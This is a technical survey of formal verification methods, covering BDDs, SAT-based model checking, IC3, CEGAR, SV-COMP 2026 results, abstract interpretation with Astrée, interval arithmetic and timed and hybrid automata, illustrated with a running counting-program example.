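A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a formula of true/false variables as a graph. Each node tests a variable and has one branch for each value, and every path ends at "true" or "false". All paths test the variables in the same order. Merging identical subgraphs and removing tests whose two branches lead to the same node keeps the graph small.

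*Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) proves that, for a fixed variable order, every Boolean function has exactly one simplified BDD. A checker can therefore tell that a set has stopped growing by comparing its BDDs before and after a step. Combining two BDDs with "and" or "or" takes time roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. To eliminate a variable, the checker sets it to false in one copy of the BDD and true in another, then combines the copies with "or".

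The order of the variables can determine whether a BDD fits in memory. An example is the formula (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ ... ∨ (aₙ ∧ bₙ), where ∧ means "and". If each a comes just before its partner b, the BDD has 2n + 2 nodes, because all that matters after each pair is whether some pair so far was true. If all the a's come first, each of their 2ⁿ combinations of values leaves a different formula about the b's, and each formula needs its own subgraph. The BDD then has 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes. With n = 20, the first order gives 42 nodes and the second gives about two million.

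The size of the BDD for y = 2x also depends on the variable order. In binary, each bit of y must equal the next lower bit of x, so the BDD is small if these matching bits are neighbours in the order and exponentially large if all the bits of x come first. Finding the best order is a hard problem, and for some functions no order helps. Bryant proved that BDDs for integer multiplication grow exponentially under every order. For numbers longer than ten bits, some outputs needed more than 100,000 nodes.

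The savings can be very large for circuits with a regular structure. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) used BDDs to verify models with more than 10²⁰ states, when checkers that listed states one by one could handle about 10⁸. Its examples were simple processor pipelines that read two registers, combined the values and wrote back the result. The version with 12-bit registers had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. An 8-bit version that computed only exclusive-or needed 42,000 BDD nodes for its step formula and took about 22 minutes to check.

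The number of BDD nodes grew only linearly with the number of bits per register, because the team had grouped the variables by bit position and only a few signals, such as the carry in an addition, passed from one group to the next. A multiplication instruction would have made the BDDs unmanageable.

### Bounded model checking

In 1999, Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu replaced BDDs with SAT solvers. Their method, bounded model checking, looks for a violation within k steps. It makes a separate copy of the variables for each moment, s₀ to sₖ, and gives the solver the formula

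I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ... ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

In the formula, *I* describes the initial states, *R* the steps and *P* the property. A solution is a complete counterexample. If there is none, the tool increases *k*. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues) presents the method as a way to avoid the sudden growth of BDDs. With an SMT solver, the method also works on unbounded integers.

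The method very quickly finds errors that take few steps to reach. When the counting program takes an input, it finds the bug with negative inputs at k = 0. But a search that finds no error usually proves nothing about longer runs. The original counting program is an exception, because at k = 100 the solver finds no violation and a further query shows that no run has a 101st step. The loop is therefore fully unrolled, which proves the assertion for unbounded integers. If the input n is unrestricted, no depth covers every run.

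### k-induction

Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck extended the idea to runs of any length in 2000. Gurfinkel and Ivrii, in *K-Induction without Unrolling*, call k-induction the first successful SAT-based technique for unbounded model checking. It has two parts:

- Base case: P holds in the first k states of every run.
- Induction step: whenever P holds in k consecutive states, it holds in the next one. These k states may start anywhere, including in unreachable states.

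Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. Larger values of k can help. For example, a system might cycle through states 0, 1 and 2, and also have two unreachable states, 3 and 4. State 3 leads to state 4, which is the only state that violates the property. Ordinary induction fails on the step from 3 to 4. Induction with k = 2 succeeds because no state leads to state 3, so state 4 never follows two consecutive states that satisfy the property.

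For the counting program, the induction step fails for every k if P is only the assertion "if x ≥ 100 then y = 200". A counterexample starts at x = 100 − k and y = 1. The next k − 1 steps keep x below 100, so P holds in all k states. One more step leads to x = 100 and y = 2k + 1, which is odd and so cannot be 200. For k above 100 the starting x is negative, which unbounded integers allow. Requiring all the states to be different doesn't help, since x changes at every step. In a finite system, that requirement ensures that any true property can be proved with a large enough k, but Bradley warns in *Understanding IC3* that this k can be prohibitively large.

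Adding the condition y = 2x makes ordinary induction succeed. The proof doesn't need x ≤ 100 as a separate condition, because y = 2x and the assertion together exclude every x above 100.

### Interpolation

In 2003, Kenneth McMillan found a way to extract such conditions from failed searches for a counterexample. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. For many theories, solvers can compute interpolants from their proofs of unsatisfiability.

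In model checking, A describes one step from the current set of states, and B describes a violation within k further steps. An interpolant contains every state reachable in that one step but none that leads to a violation within k steps. The checker adds these states to the current set and repeats. If the set stops growing, it is an inductive invariant. If the solver finds a violation starting from the enlarged set, the violation may be spurious, so the checker restarts with a larger k.

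For the first step of the counting program, "x = 1 and y = 2" is a valid interpolant, and so is "y = 2x and x ≤ 100". The second ends the search immediately, while the first only gives the same result as unrolling.

### IC3

Bradley (2011), in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, introduced IC3, which asks the solver about only one step at a time. IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, keeps a series of formulas called frames. The frame F₀ describes the initial states, and Fᵢ over-approximates the states reachable in at most i steps. Each frame implies the next, and every step from Fᵢ leads into Fᵢ₊₁. The algorithm first checks that no violation occurs within one step of the start, sets F₁ to the property, and then proceeds from k = 1:

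1. Ask whether some state s in the last frame, Fₖ, can reach a violation in one step. Such a state is a counterexample to induction.
2. If there is one, look for a clause that excludes s, holds initially and survives one step from an earlier frame. Drop literals from the clause while these conditions still hold, so that it excludes as many other states as possible. Add it to the frames for which it is valid.
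3. If a predecessor of s prevents the exclusion of s from Fₖ, exclude the predecessor first in the same way. A chain of predecessors that reaches an initial state is a real counterexample to the property.
4. When Fₖ has no steps to a violation, add a new frame and copy each clause forward if it still holds after another step.
5. If two neighbouring frames are equal, stop. Every step from that frame leads back into it, so it is an inductive invariant. Otherwise, increase k and return to step 1.

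Suppose a circuit must not reach the state where a and c are true and b is false. The clause (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) excludes only that combination. If (¬a ∨ b) also meets the conditions, it excludes twice as many states, including some the solver has not yet returned.

The frames solve a problem that Bradley's earlier algorithm could not, because it accepted a clause only if it was inductive given the property and the clauses already found. Sometimes two conditions are inductive only together. In one of Bradley's examples, x and y start at 1 and each step replaces both with x + y. Neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive alone, because the other variable could be very negative, but the pair is. IC3 can accept clauses that hold for a limited number of steps and later move them forward together.

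For the counting program, F₁ is the assertion, and the solver might return the state (99, 0), which leads to (100, 2). Excluding only this state wouldn't help, because the solver could return (99, 1) next, and there are infinitely many others. The condition x ≤ 1 excludes them all from F₁, but the step from (1, 2) to (2, 4) violates it, so it can't move to F₂. A proof using a series of such bounds would need about 100 frames. The condition y ≥ 2x also excludes (99, 0), and every step preserves it. A second counterexample, such as (99, 300), can yield the condition y ≤ 2x. Both conditions then move to F₂, making the two frames equal, which completes the proof.

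IC3 would therefore have to learn y = 2x. The original algorithm couldn't learn this by dropping literals, because the clause "x ≠ 99 or y ≠ 0" shrinks only to "x ≠ 99" or "y ≠ 0". Versions for arithmetic need another source of conditions, such as interpolation.

IC3 always terminates on finite systems, and its queries are small. Bradley reported that a typical run on a nontrivial problem made tens of thousands of queries and produced hundreds or thousands of clauses. His first version came third in the 2010 hardware model checking competition, although it used an outdated SAT solver. Bounded model checking often finds bugs faster, but according to Bradley, industrial users have found deep bugs with IC3 that other formal techniques missed.

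### Predicate abstraction and CEGAR

Another approach reduces a program with infinitely many states to a finite model. In predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced in 1997, the tool keeps only the truth values of a few chosen conditions, called predicates. All program states that agree on these conditions become one abstract state. The model has a step from one abstract state to another if the program has a step from some member of the first to some member of the second. The model therefore over-approximates the program, so any safety property proved for the model also holds for the program.

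The difficulty is choosing the predicates. In 2000, Edmund Clarke and colleagues published a general method for improving an abstraction automatically, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). For the counting program, the tool might start with the predicates x ≥ 100 and y = 200, which appear in the loop test and the assertion:

1. Abstract and check. The initial state has both predicates false. Some states of this kind, such as (99, 0), lead in one step to x ≥ 100 with y ≠ 200, so the checker reports a violation after one step.
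2. Replay. The real program goes from (0, 0) to (1, 2), where the loop has not ended. The solver confirms that the counterexample is spurious.
3. Refine. Let A be "x = 0 and y = 0", and let B be "one step ends the loop with y ≠ 200". The condition y = 2x is an interpolant, because with y = 2x the loop can end only by going from (99, 198) to (100, 200). The tool adds it as a predicate.
4. Repeat. The new model has only two reachable abstract states. In one, y = 2x and the loop is still running. In the other, x ≥ 100 and y = 200. The assertion holds.

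Whether refinement ends, and how soon, depends on the interpolants. In step 3, "x = 0" would also have been valid. It removes the one-step counterexample, but the next model has a spurious counterexample with two steps. The tool might then add "x = 1", then "x = 2", and so on. This ends after about 100 rounds for the original program. For the version with an input n, it can continue forever, adding "x = k and y = 2k" for each k, because each refinement removes one false counterexample and leaves infinitely many longer ones. A finite system allows only finitely many refinements, so the process must end. For programs in general, better interpolants can help, but no method can always succeed because the halting problem is undecidable.

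Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani made CEGAR practical for C code with SLAM, a tool they developed at Microsoft. It checked whether Windows device drivers followed the rules for calling the operating system, such as never acquiring a lock the driver already holds. SLAM translated each driver into a program with only true/false variables, checked that program, and added predicates when a counterexample turned out to be spurious. It found these predicates by symbolically replaying the counterexample's path, while later tools such as BLAST derived them from interpolants. Because the rules often depend on a few flags and branch conditions, a small set of predicates can be enough even for a long driver. Microsoft later distributed a tool based on SLAM, Static Driver Verifier, to driver developers.

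### SV-COMP 2026

The software verification competition SV-COMP tests these methods on programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports results for 36,402 C tasks. Each task pairs a program with a property, such as memory safety, termination or the absence of overflow. A verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. It earned two points for a correct proof and one for a correct bug report, and lost 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. The maximum overall score was 60,609.

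| Verifier | Score | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs | Correct but unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 31,472 | 16,550 | 7 | 3 | 736 |
| CPAchecker | 27,979 | 21,632 | 4 | 0 | 930 |
| Symbiotic | 25,471 | 16,158 | 2 | 3 | 347 |

CPAchecker solved 59% of the tasks, far more than UAutomizer, but came second because the overall score gives categories equal weight regardless of their size. Much of its lead in solved tasks came from one group of 6,789 programs, on which CPAchecker scored 8,628 points and UAutomizer scored 664 (SV-COMP 2026 results page).

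The three leaders gave only 19 wrong answers between them, though heavy penalties for wrong answers encourage developers to have their tools return no answer when a result is uncertain. Other tools were less reliable. The third-placed verifier for concurrent programs, iekke, raised 44 false alarms and produced 22 wrong proofs on 3,124 tasks.

Industrial code remains difficult to verify. One set of tasks comes from Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from the rest of a computer. The organisers expanded this set from 146 tasks to 836. The best score was 71 out of a possible 1,014, and UAutomizer scored zero.

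For many tasks, a correct answer earns points only if it comes with a witness that a separate tool, called a validator, confirms. A violation witness describes how to reach the error. A correctness witness usually gives invariants, such as y = 2x and x ≤ 100, so the validator can check the proof without finding the invariants itself. Validators had five minutes to check a correctness witness and 90 seconds to check a violation witness.

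This evidence is weaker than a checked SAT proof. Several of the validators are also competing verifiers, and they make mistakes too. UAutomizer, the best validator of correctness witnesses, handled 74,061 correctly and wrongly confirmed 11, but these figures depend partly on votes among validators about which witnesses were right. The competition has no usable format for correctness witnesses for memory safety, or for many programs with arrays or floating-point numbers, so in those cases it accepts a correct answer of "true" without a witness.

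All three leading tools combine several methods. Beyer and Strejček list nearly twenty techniques for CPAchecker and about ten each for UAutomizer and Symbiotic. UAutomizer is built around CEGAR, using interpolants to show why a path is impossible and automata to exclude many similar paths at once. CPAchecker runs several analyses, including predicate abstraction and k-induction, while Symbiotic relies mainly on symbolic execution. In the separate ranking for proofs alone, UAutomizer came first, followed by Goblint and Mopsa, which are both based on abstract interpretation. Goblint used 24 hours of processor time for 10,364 proofs, and UAutomizer used about 200 hours for 11,686.

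## Abstract interpretation and interval arithmetic

Abstract interpretation, which Goblint uses for its fast proofs, runs a program on descriptions of sets of states, such as "x lies between 0 and 100", instead of on single states. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory in 1977, and predicate abstraction is a special case of it.

### Concrete and abstract lattices

Abstract interpretation connects two ordered collections. The concrete one contains all sets of program states, ordered by inclusion. The abstract one contains descriptions that a computer can store, with more precise descriptions below less precise ones. An interval description gives each variable a lower and an upper bound. The interval [2, 3] is more precise than [0, 5], so it is below [0, 5] in the order, written [2, 3] ⊑ [0, 5].

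Both collections are lattices, which means any two elements have a least upper bound, called their join, and a greatest lower bound, called their meet. The join of two sets is their union, but the join of the intervals [0, 0] and [2, 2] is [0, 2], which also contains 1.

Two functions translate between the lattices:

- The concretisation function γ turns a description into the set of all states it allows. For an integer variable, γ([0, 2]) = {0, 1, 2}.
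- The abstraction function α turns a set into the most precise description that covers it. For example, α({0, 2}) = [0, 2].

α and γ form a Galois connection if α(C) ⊑ A holds exactly when C ⊆ γ(A). Some useful kinds of description have no α. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) gives the example of describing a disc by a polygon. We can always shrink a polygon around the disc by adding another side, so there is no smallest one. An analyser can still use polygons, because soundness depends only on γ.

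For each operation f of the program, the analyser needs a transfer function f#, which works on descriptions. It is sound if, for every description A,

f(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(f#(A)).

The new description must cover every state that the real operation can produce from any state the old one covers. For y := y + 2, the transfer function adds 2 to both bounds of y.

Sound transfer functions stay sound when we apply them one after another, but small losses of precision can add up. Suppose a program doubles an integer that is 0 or 1 and then keeps only results of at most 1. Only 0 remains, but an interval analysis goes from [0, 1] to [0, 2] and then to [0, 1], even though it uses the best possible transfer function for each operation.

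### Why the analyser is correct by construction

Let F(X) be the set that contains the initial states and every state the program can reach in one step from X. The set of all reachable states is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set with F(X) = X. A theorem by Alfred Tarski shows that this set exists and that any X with F(X) ⊆ X contains it. F(X) ⊆ X means that X contains the initial states and that no step leaves X, so X is an inductive invariant.

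The analyser combines its transfer functions into a sound counterpart F# and looks for a description A with F#(A) ⊑ A. If it finds one, then

F(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(F#(A)) ⊆ γ(A).

The first inclusion is the soundness condition, and the second holds because γ preserves the order. So γ(A) is an inductive invariant and contains every reachable state. The designers have to prove soundness only once for each kind of operation, and the argument then covers every program the analyser accepts. The argument also doesn't depend on how the analyser found A, so A can be a guess.

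The guarantee depends on the concrete semantics, the mathematical definition of what each operation does. If that definition doesn't match the programming language, the results may be wrong. Urban and Miné also note that designers usually prove soundness on paper, which leaves room for mistakes in the proofs and bugs in the code. The developers of the analyser Verasco wrote their proofs in a proof assistant instead, which took much more effort.

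### Widening and narrowing

If the analyser applied F# again and again to the counting program, the interval for x would settle at [0, 100] after about 100 rounds, but the interval for y would keep growing, because separate intervals don't record how y depends on x. They allow x = 0 together with the largest y so far, so another pass through the loop can always add 2 more to y.

The Cousots solved this with widening, which compares the old and new descriptions after a pass. It keeps every bound that has not moved and replaces every bound that has moved with infinity. The analysis of the states at the loop test then goes as follows:

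| Stage | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Join with the result of one pass | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Widening | [0, ∞) | [0, ∞) |
| Narrowing | [0, 100] | [0, ∞) |

After widening, another pass adds no new values, so the analyser has found an invariant. Each bound can jump to infinity only once, so the analysis always ends, and it takes the same number of rounds even if we replace 100 with a billion.

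Narrowing then recovers some of the lost precision by computing one more pass from the widened result and replacing infinite bounds with the new ones. The test x < 100 restricts x to [0, 99] inside the loop, the assignment changes this to [1, 100], and the join with the initial value gives [0, 100]. No test restricts y, so its upper bound stays infinite. At exit the analysis gives x = 100 and y ≥ 0, which does not prove y = 200.

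Narrowing can also fail when intervals are precise enough. In one of Miné's examples, each pass may leave a counter alone or raise it by 1, and the program resets the counter to 0 when it exceeds 40. After widening to [0, ∞), another pass gives [0, ∞) again because any value may remain unchanged, so narrowing can't recover a finite bound. Widening with thresholds tries chosen values before infinity, and it finds the invariant [0, 40] if 40 is one of them. Designers often take thresholds from array sizes or use powers of two. In the counting program, thresholds can't help with y because no finite upper bound is stable.

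Widening can also give a more precise result from a less precise starting interval. For example, suppose a loop adds 2 to v while v ≤ 50. If v starts at 1, widening without narrowing gives v ≥ 51 at exit. If v starts anywhere in [1, 52], the first pass adds no new values, and the result is [51, 52].

### Octagons, polyhedra and zonotopes

To prove the assertion, an analyser needs descriptions that relate x and y. Each kind of description, together with its operations, forms an abstract domain:

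| Domain | What it can express | Cost with n variables | Result at exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | bounds on single variables | proportional to n | x = 100, y ≥ 0 |
| Octagons | bounds on x, y, x + y and x − y | n² memory, n³ time | x = 100, y ≥ 100 |
| Affine equalities | linear equations | n² memory, n³ time | y = 2x |
| Polyhedra | linear inequalities | exponential in the worst case | x = 100, y = 200 |

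The smallest octagon around the reachable states includes the conditions 0 ≤ x ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ y − x ≤ 100. It can't prove the assertion, because at x = 100 it allows any y from 100 to 200. An actual octagon analysis is even less precise, because this octagon is not inductive. It contains (0, 100), and one step from there leads to (1, 102), where y − x is 101. The upper bound on y − x therefore keeps increasing until widening removes it, leaving only y ≥ x.

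The affine-equality domain, which Michael Karr introduced in 1976, finds the relation immediately. The first two states are (0, 0) and (1, 2), and their join is the line through them, y = 2x. Every later state lies on that line. But the domain can't express inequalities, so it ignores tests such as x < 100 and gives no information about x alone at exit.

Polyhedra can express both. If the analyser runs two passes before widening, y = 2x and x ≥ 0 stay the same while the upper bound on x rises from 1 to 2. Widening drops that bound, narrowing restores it as x ≤ 100, and the assertion follows at exit. The usual implementation stores each polyhedron as both a list of inequalities and a list of corners, because some operations are much easier on one list than on the other. The exponential growth comes from the list of corners. A cube in n dimensions has only 2n inequalities but 2ⁿ corners, which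 is over a billion for 30 variables.

Proving the assertion takes less computation if we run interval analysis and affine-equality analysis side by side and pass facts between them, much as SMT solvers pass equalities between theory solvers. The interval analysis gives x = 100 and the affine-equality analysis gives y = 2x, so y = 200.

Zonotopes represent relations between variables by writing each variable as a constant plus multiples of noise symbols, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, that the variables can share. Each symbol can take any value from −1 to 1. For example, x = 50 + 50ε₁ and y = 100 + 100ε₁ describe the line segment from (0, 0) to (100, 200), and sharing ε₁ preserves the relation y = 2x. With two variables and more symbols, the shape is a parallelogram, a hexagon or another polygon that is symmetric about its centre.

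Adding and scaling variables is exact for zonotopes and takes time proportional to the number of symbols. Tests and joins are harder. Cutting a zonotope with a straight line usually leaves a piece that is not a zonotope, so the analyser has to over-approximate it. Zonotopes are therefore best suited to long numerical calculations with few branches. The analyser Fluctuat uses them to estimate rounding errors in control programs. Urban's *Formal Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2018 version for certifying neural networks.

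### False alarms and Astrée

Even a short program can cause a false alarm. In one of Miné's examples, a program takes x from [−10, 10], handles x = 0 separately, and otherwise divides x by its absolute value. The division is safe, but an interval can't leave out the 0 in the middle of [−10, 10], so the analyser warns of a division by zero. A backward analysis can dismiss the alarm. It assumes that the divisor is 0 and works back to x = 0, which contradicts the condition that the program divides only when x ≠ 0.

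A few false alarms are tolerable in a bug-finding tool. Miné (2013), in *Static analysis by abstract interpretation*, notes that Polyspace Analyzer detected the Ariane 5 error in the late 1990s. But to prove that a program has no run-time errors, someone has to examine every alarm, and a thousand alarms can make the analysis useless.

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in 2001 to check one kind of program, aircraft control software, without raising false alarms. They started with a simpler analyser that raised about 1,200 false alarms on an Airbus flight-control program. They traced the alarms to facts that the analysis had lost, and added or refined domains to preserve those facts, which reduced the number of false alarms to 11. In November 2003, Astrée took less than an hour and a half to prove that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus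 A340, with 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors.

Some of the added domains are useful for few other programs. Flight-control software smooths sensor readings with digital filters, which repeatedly combine the latest values. In a simplified example, each step rotates the point (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin and moves it 10% closer. The point stays near the origin, but interval analysis finds no bound because it encloses the possible points in an upright square. After each step, the smallest upright square that contains the rotated one is 27% wider than before. A disc around the origin maps into itself, and for real filters an ellipse has the same property, so the team added a domain of ellipses.

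Another domain uses the system clock. A program may count events without testing the counter, so widening sends its upper bound to infinity and the analyser warns of an overflow. If the counter rises at most once every 10 milliseconds and no flight lasts more than ten hours, it can't exceed 3.6 million, which fits in 32 bits. The proof depends on the limit on flight time, which the user has to supply.

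Astrée also avoids domains that require heavy computation. Miné, in *(Non-Relational) Numerical Abstract Domains*, reports that it uses intervals and octagons but not polyhedra, and that it analysed Airbus programs of up to a million lines in about 40 hours with no alarms. Astrée applies octagons only to small groups of related variables, because their running time is cubic in the number of variables and would be far too slow for the thousands in such a program. By 2021 Astrée had over 40 domains, according to Urban and Miné.

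These results don't carry over to software in general. *Abstract Interpretation* describes industrial tools with few or no false alarms as specific to certain families of properties and programs. The Airbus programs are unusually regular, and the designers could study them before choosing the domains. Astrée checks only for run-time errors and violations of assertions in the code, so the absence of alarms doesn't show that the software steers the aircraft correctly.

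### Outward rounding

Control programs calculate with floating-point numbers, so an analyser has to account for rounding. Miné describes a simple method in which the analyser treats each result as the exact result multiplied by an unknown number from a small fixed interval around 1, plus another unknown number from a small fixed interval around 0.

Numerical analysts use intervals for a related purpose, to turn an ordinary calculation into a proof about real numbers. Ramon Moore developed interval arithmetic for this in the 1960s. Sums and products of intervals follow the same rules as in program analysis:

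- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.

The computer must also round outward, which means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three significant digits, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. Multiplying by 3 gives [0.999, 1.002], which rounds to [0.999, 1.01]. The result is slightly too wide, but it contains the true value, 1. Modern processors can round in either direction, so each operation stays fast.

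### The dependency problem and the wrapping effect

Rounding usually widens an interval very little. Intervals widen much more when a variable appears more than once in a formula. Consider x(1 − x) for x in [0, 1]. Both factors lie in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for the product. The true range is [0, 1/4], because x and 1 − x can't both be close to 1. This is called the dependency problem. Like the failure on the counting program, it occurs because separate intervals do not record how quantities are related.

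Sometimes we can rewrite the formula so that x appears only once. For 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², which equals x(1 − x), interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, 1/4]. If no such form exists, we can split the input interval. With ten equal pieces, the largest upper bound for x(1 − x) falls to 0.3, and with 100 it falls to 0.255. But splitting each of five variables into 100 pieces would make ten billion boxes.

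Calculations with many steps suffer from the wrapping effect, which we have already seen in the filter. If we turn a square by 45 degrees and enclose it in an upright square, the new square is √2 times as wide. If we repeat this step on each new enclosure, then after eight steps the original square is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. After ten full turns, it is about a trillion times as wide. Any method that follows a moving object and encloses it in an upright box after each step has this problem.

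Affine arithmetic reduces both losses by calculating with noise symbols, which zonotopes also use. We can write the square as x = ε₁ and y = ε₂. After the first turn, x = (ε₁ − ε₂)/√2 and y = (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2, which describe the tilted square exactly. After eight turns, the formulas are back to x = ε₁ and y = ε₂, apart from rounding errors.

Affine arithmetic is less accurate for products. For x in [0, 1] we write x = 1/2 + ε₁/2, so x(1 − x) = 1/4 − ε₁²/4. Affine arithmetic can't represent the squared term, so the standard rule replaces it with a term in a new symbol, giving 1/4 + ε₂/4. The resulting range, [0, 1/2], is narrower than the [0, 1] from interval arithmetic but still twice as wide as the true range, [0, 1/4].

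Taylor models, which Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed in the 1990s, keep such higher powers. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], the function eˣ equals 1 + x + x²/2 plus an error in [−0.0002, 0.0002]. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a range of about [−0.2, 0.21] for eˣ − 1 − x. With the Taylor model, 1 and x cancel, leaving x²/2 and the error, so the range lies within [−0.0002, 0.0052]. The true range is about [0, 0.0052].

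The extra precision requires more time and memory. A polynomial of degree 10 in six variables has up to 8,008 coefficients, which the computer must update at every step. Taylor models therefore work best for systems with few variables and smooth behaviour.

### The Lorenz attractor and the Euler equations

Interval methods have settled questions about differential equations that simulation alone could not answer. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied three simple equations for a heated fluid:

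- x′ = 10(y − x)
- y′ = 28x − y − xz
- z′ = xy − (8/3)z

Here x′, y′ and z′ are the rates at which the variables change. Computer pictures show solutions approaching a butterfly-shaped set and moving around it chaotically. But chaos magnifies every rounding error, so a computed path soon differs greatly from the true one, and the pictures could have been misleading. The fourteenth problem on Smale's 1998 list was to determine whether the equations really have such a strange attractor.

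Warwick Tucker proved that they do, in work published between 1999 and 2002. He studied where solutions cross the plane z = 27 from above, and covered a region of that plane with small rectangles. For each rectangle, a program enclosed all the solutions starting there until they crossed the plane again, and split the rectangle whenever the enclosure grew too large. Tools for hybrid systems compute similar enclosures, called flowpipes.

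The interval computation proved that solutions which return to the plane land inside the same region, so the region is an inductive invariant for the crossings. It also proved that the motion stretches small differences between neighbouring solutions in certain directions and maps these directions into one another. Together with existing theory, these results imply that the attractor exists, is chaotic, and survives small changes to the equations.

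The program could not handle solutions that pass close to the origin, because they can take arbitrarily long to leave. Tucker covered those solutions with a separate mathematical argument. In 2018 Fabian Immler published a check of the numerical part, using a differential-equation solver verified in the proof assistant Isabelle.

More recently, Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved a result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They showed that a smooth flow with finite energy, inside a cylinder with a solid wall, can develop a singularity, meaning that the fluid's rate of rotation at some point becomes infinite in finite time. Simulations by Guo Luo and Hou had suggested this in 2014, but a simulation can't distinguish an infinite value from a very large one. Chen and Hou posted their proof in two parts in 2022 and 2023, and journal versions appeared in 2025.

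Chen and Hou first changed the variables to zoom in on the singularity at the rate it forms. In the new variables, a flow that approaches the singularity looks almost stationary, so they computed an approximate stationary flow numerically. They then used interval arithmetic to prove an upper bound on how far this flow is from satisfying the equations, and to bound the constants in their stability estimates. These bounds showed that the error is small enough for the flow's stability to control it. An exact solution that starts close to the approximate flow therefore stays close to it and becomes singular. The argument relies on the wall, so it does not cover a fluid that fills all of space.

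## Real-time, hybrid and probabilistic systems

The Lorenz and Euler proofs concern equations that never change. In a heating system or an aircraft, software switches between different equations, often at particular times, and some events are random. A model checker can still decide every safety question about a finite system with exact clocks, but this becomes impossible once the system contains slightly more general continuous motion.

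### Timed automata

An ordinary transition system records the order of events but not the time between them. The simplest way to add time is to count fixed ticks, say one every millisecond, but this can exclude behaviour that real time allows. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) gives an example in which the delays between pairs of events must keep getting shorter forever, which is impossible if every event has to fall on a tick, however short the ticks are.

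They therefore added real-valued clocks to finite automata. All clocks start at 0 and advance at the same rate. A step can have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes the step, and it can reset some clocks to 0. Bengtsson and Yi, in *Timed Automata*, use the example of a lamp with one button and one clock x:

- When the lamp is off, a press turns it on dimly and resets x.
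- When it is dim, a press makes it bright if x ≤ 10 and turns it off if x > 10.
- When it is bright, a press turns it off.

A guard permits a step but doesn't force it. To force a step by a deadline, the designer adds a condition such as x ≤ 50 to a location, and the automaton must leave that location before the condition becomes false.

The lamp has infinitely many states, because x can be any non-negative number, but most differences between them don't matter. The guards compare x only with 10, so the lamp behaves the same way at x = 12 and x = 500, and the method puts all values above 10 in one class. Up to 10, it distinguishes only the whole numbers and the gaps between them, which brings the total to 22 classes of clock values.

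With two clocks, we also need to know which one will reach its next whole number first. If x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, then y reaches 1 before x does, and the same is true at x = 0.1 and y = 0.2. Alur and Dill put two clock settings in the same region if they agree on three things:

- the whole-number part of each clock, up to the largest constant that the guards compare it with;
- which clocks are exactly at a whole number;
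- the order of the fractional parts.

Two settings in the same region satisfy the same guards and pass through the same regions as time advances. We can therefore replace the clock values with regions and search the resulting finite graph. With two clocks and largest constants of 2 and 1, there are 28 regions. In general, n clocks with largest constants c₁, ..., cₙ have at most n! × 2ⁿ × (2c₁ + 2) × ... × (2cₙ + 2) regions. For ten clocks with constants up to 100, this bound is about 4 × 10³².

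A search can guess a path one region at a time and store only its current position instead of the whole graph, so it needs memory polynomial in the size of the automaton. Alur and Dill proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. They also proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether one timed automaton allows every timed behaviour of another, which limits refinement checking. The question is decidable if the first automaton is deterministic.

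Practical tools such as UPPAAL work with zones, which usually combine many regions. A zone is a set of clock values described by bounds on single clocks and on differences between two clocks, such as "x ≤ 10 and y − x = 10". The tool stores these bounds in a matrix with one entry for each pair of clocks. For the lamp, the zone graph has 8 states, while the region graph has more than 50.

The search can keep producing new zones forever. If a loop resets x every 10 seconds but never resets y, each pass produces a new zone with a larger y − x. UPPAAL prevents this by dropping bounds larger than any constant in the guards. Bengtsson and Yi compare this step to widening. Widening can cause false alarms, but this step keeps the answer exact as long as no guard tests the difference between two clocks.

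### Hybrid automata and undecidability

In a timed automaton, all clocks run at the same rate. Real clocks drift, and temperatures and positions follow other equations, so a hybrid automaton gives each location its own rule for how the variables change.

Suppose a thermostat reads the temperature every six minutes. It turns the heater on if the temperature is below 19 degrees and off if it is above 21. The temperature rises by 2 to 4 degrees an hour while the heater is on and falls by 1 to 2 degrees an hour while it is off. The automaton has two locations, "on" and "off", and two variables, the temperature and a clock that resets at each reading. If the temperature starts at 20, it never exceeds 21.4, because the heater is on after a reading only if the temperature was at most 21, and the temperature can rise by at most 0.4 before the next reading. Similarly, it never falls below 18.8.

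No algorithm can do this for every hybrid automaton. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) studies automata in which each variable's rate of change lies within a fixed interval, as in the thermostat. It proves that reachability is decidable in polynomial memory if the automaton never compares variables that have different rates and gives a variable a new value whenever the interval for its rate changes. The algorithm translates such an automaton into a timed automaton that tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each variable.

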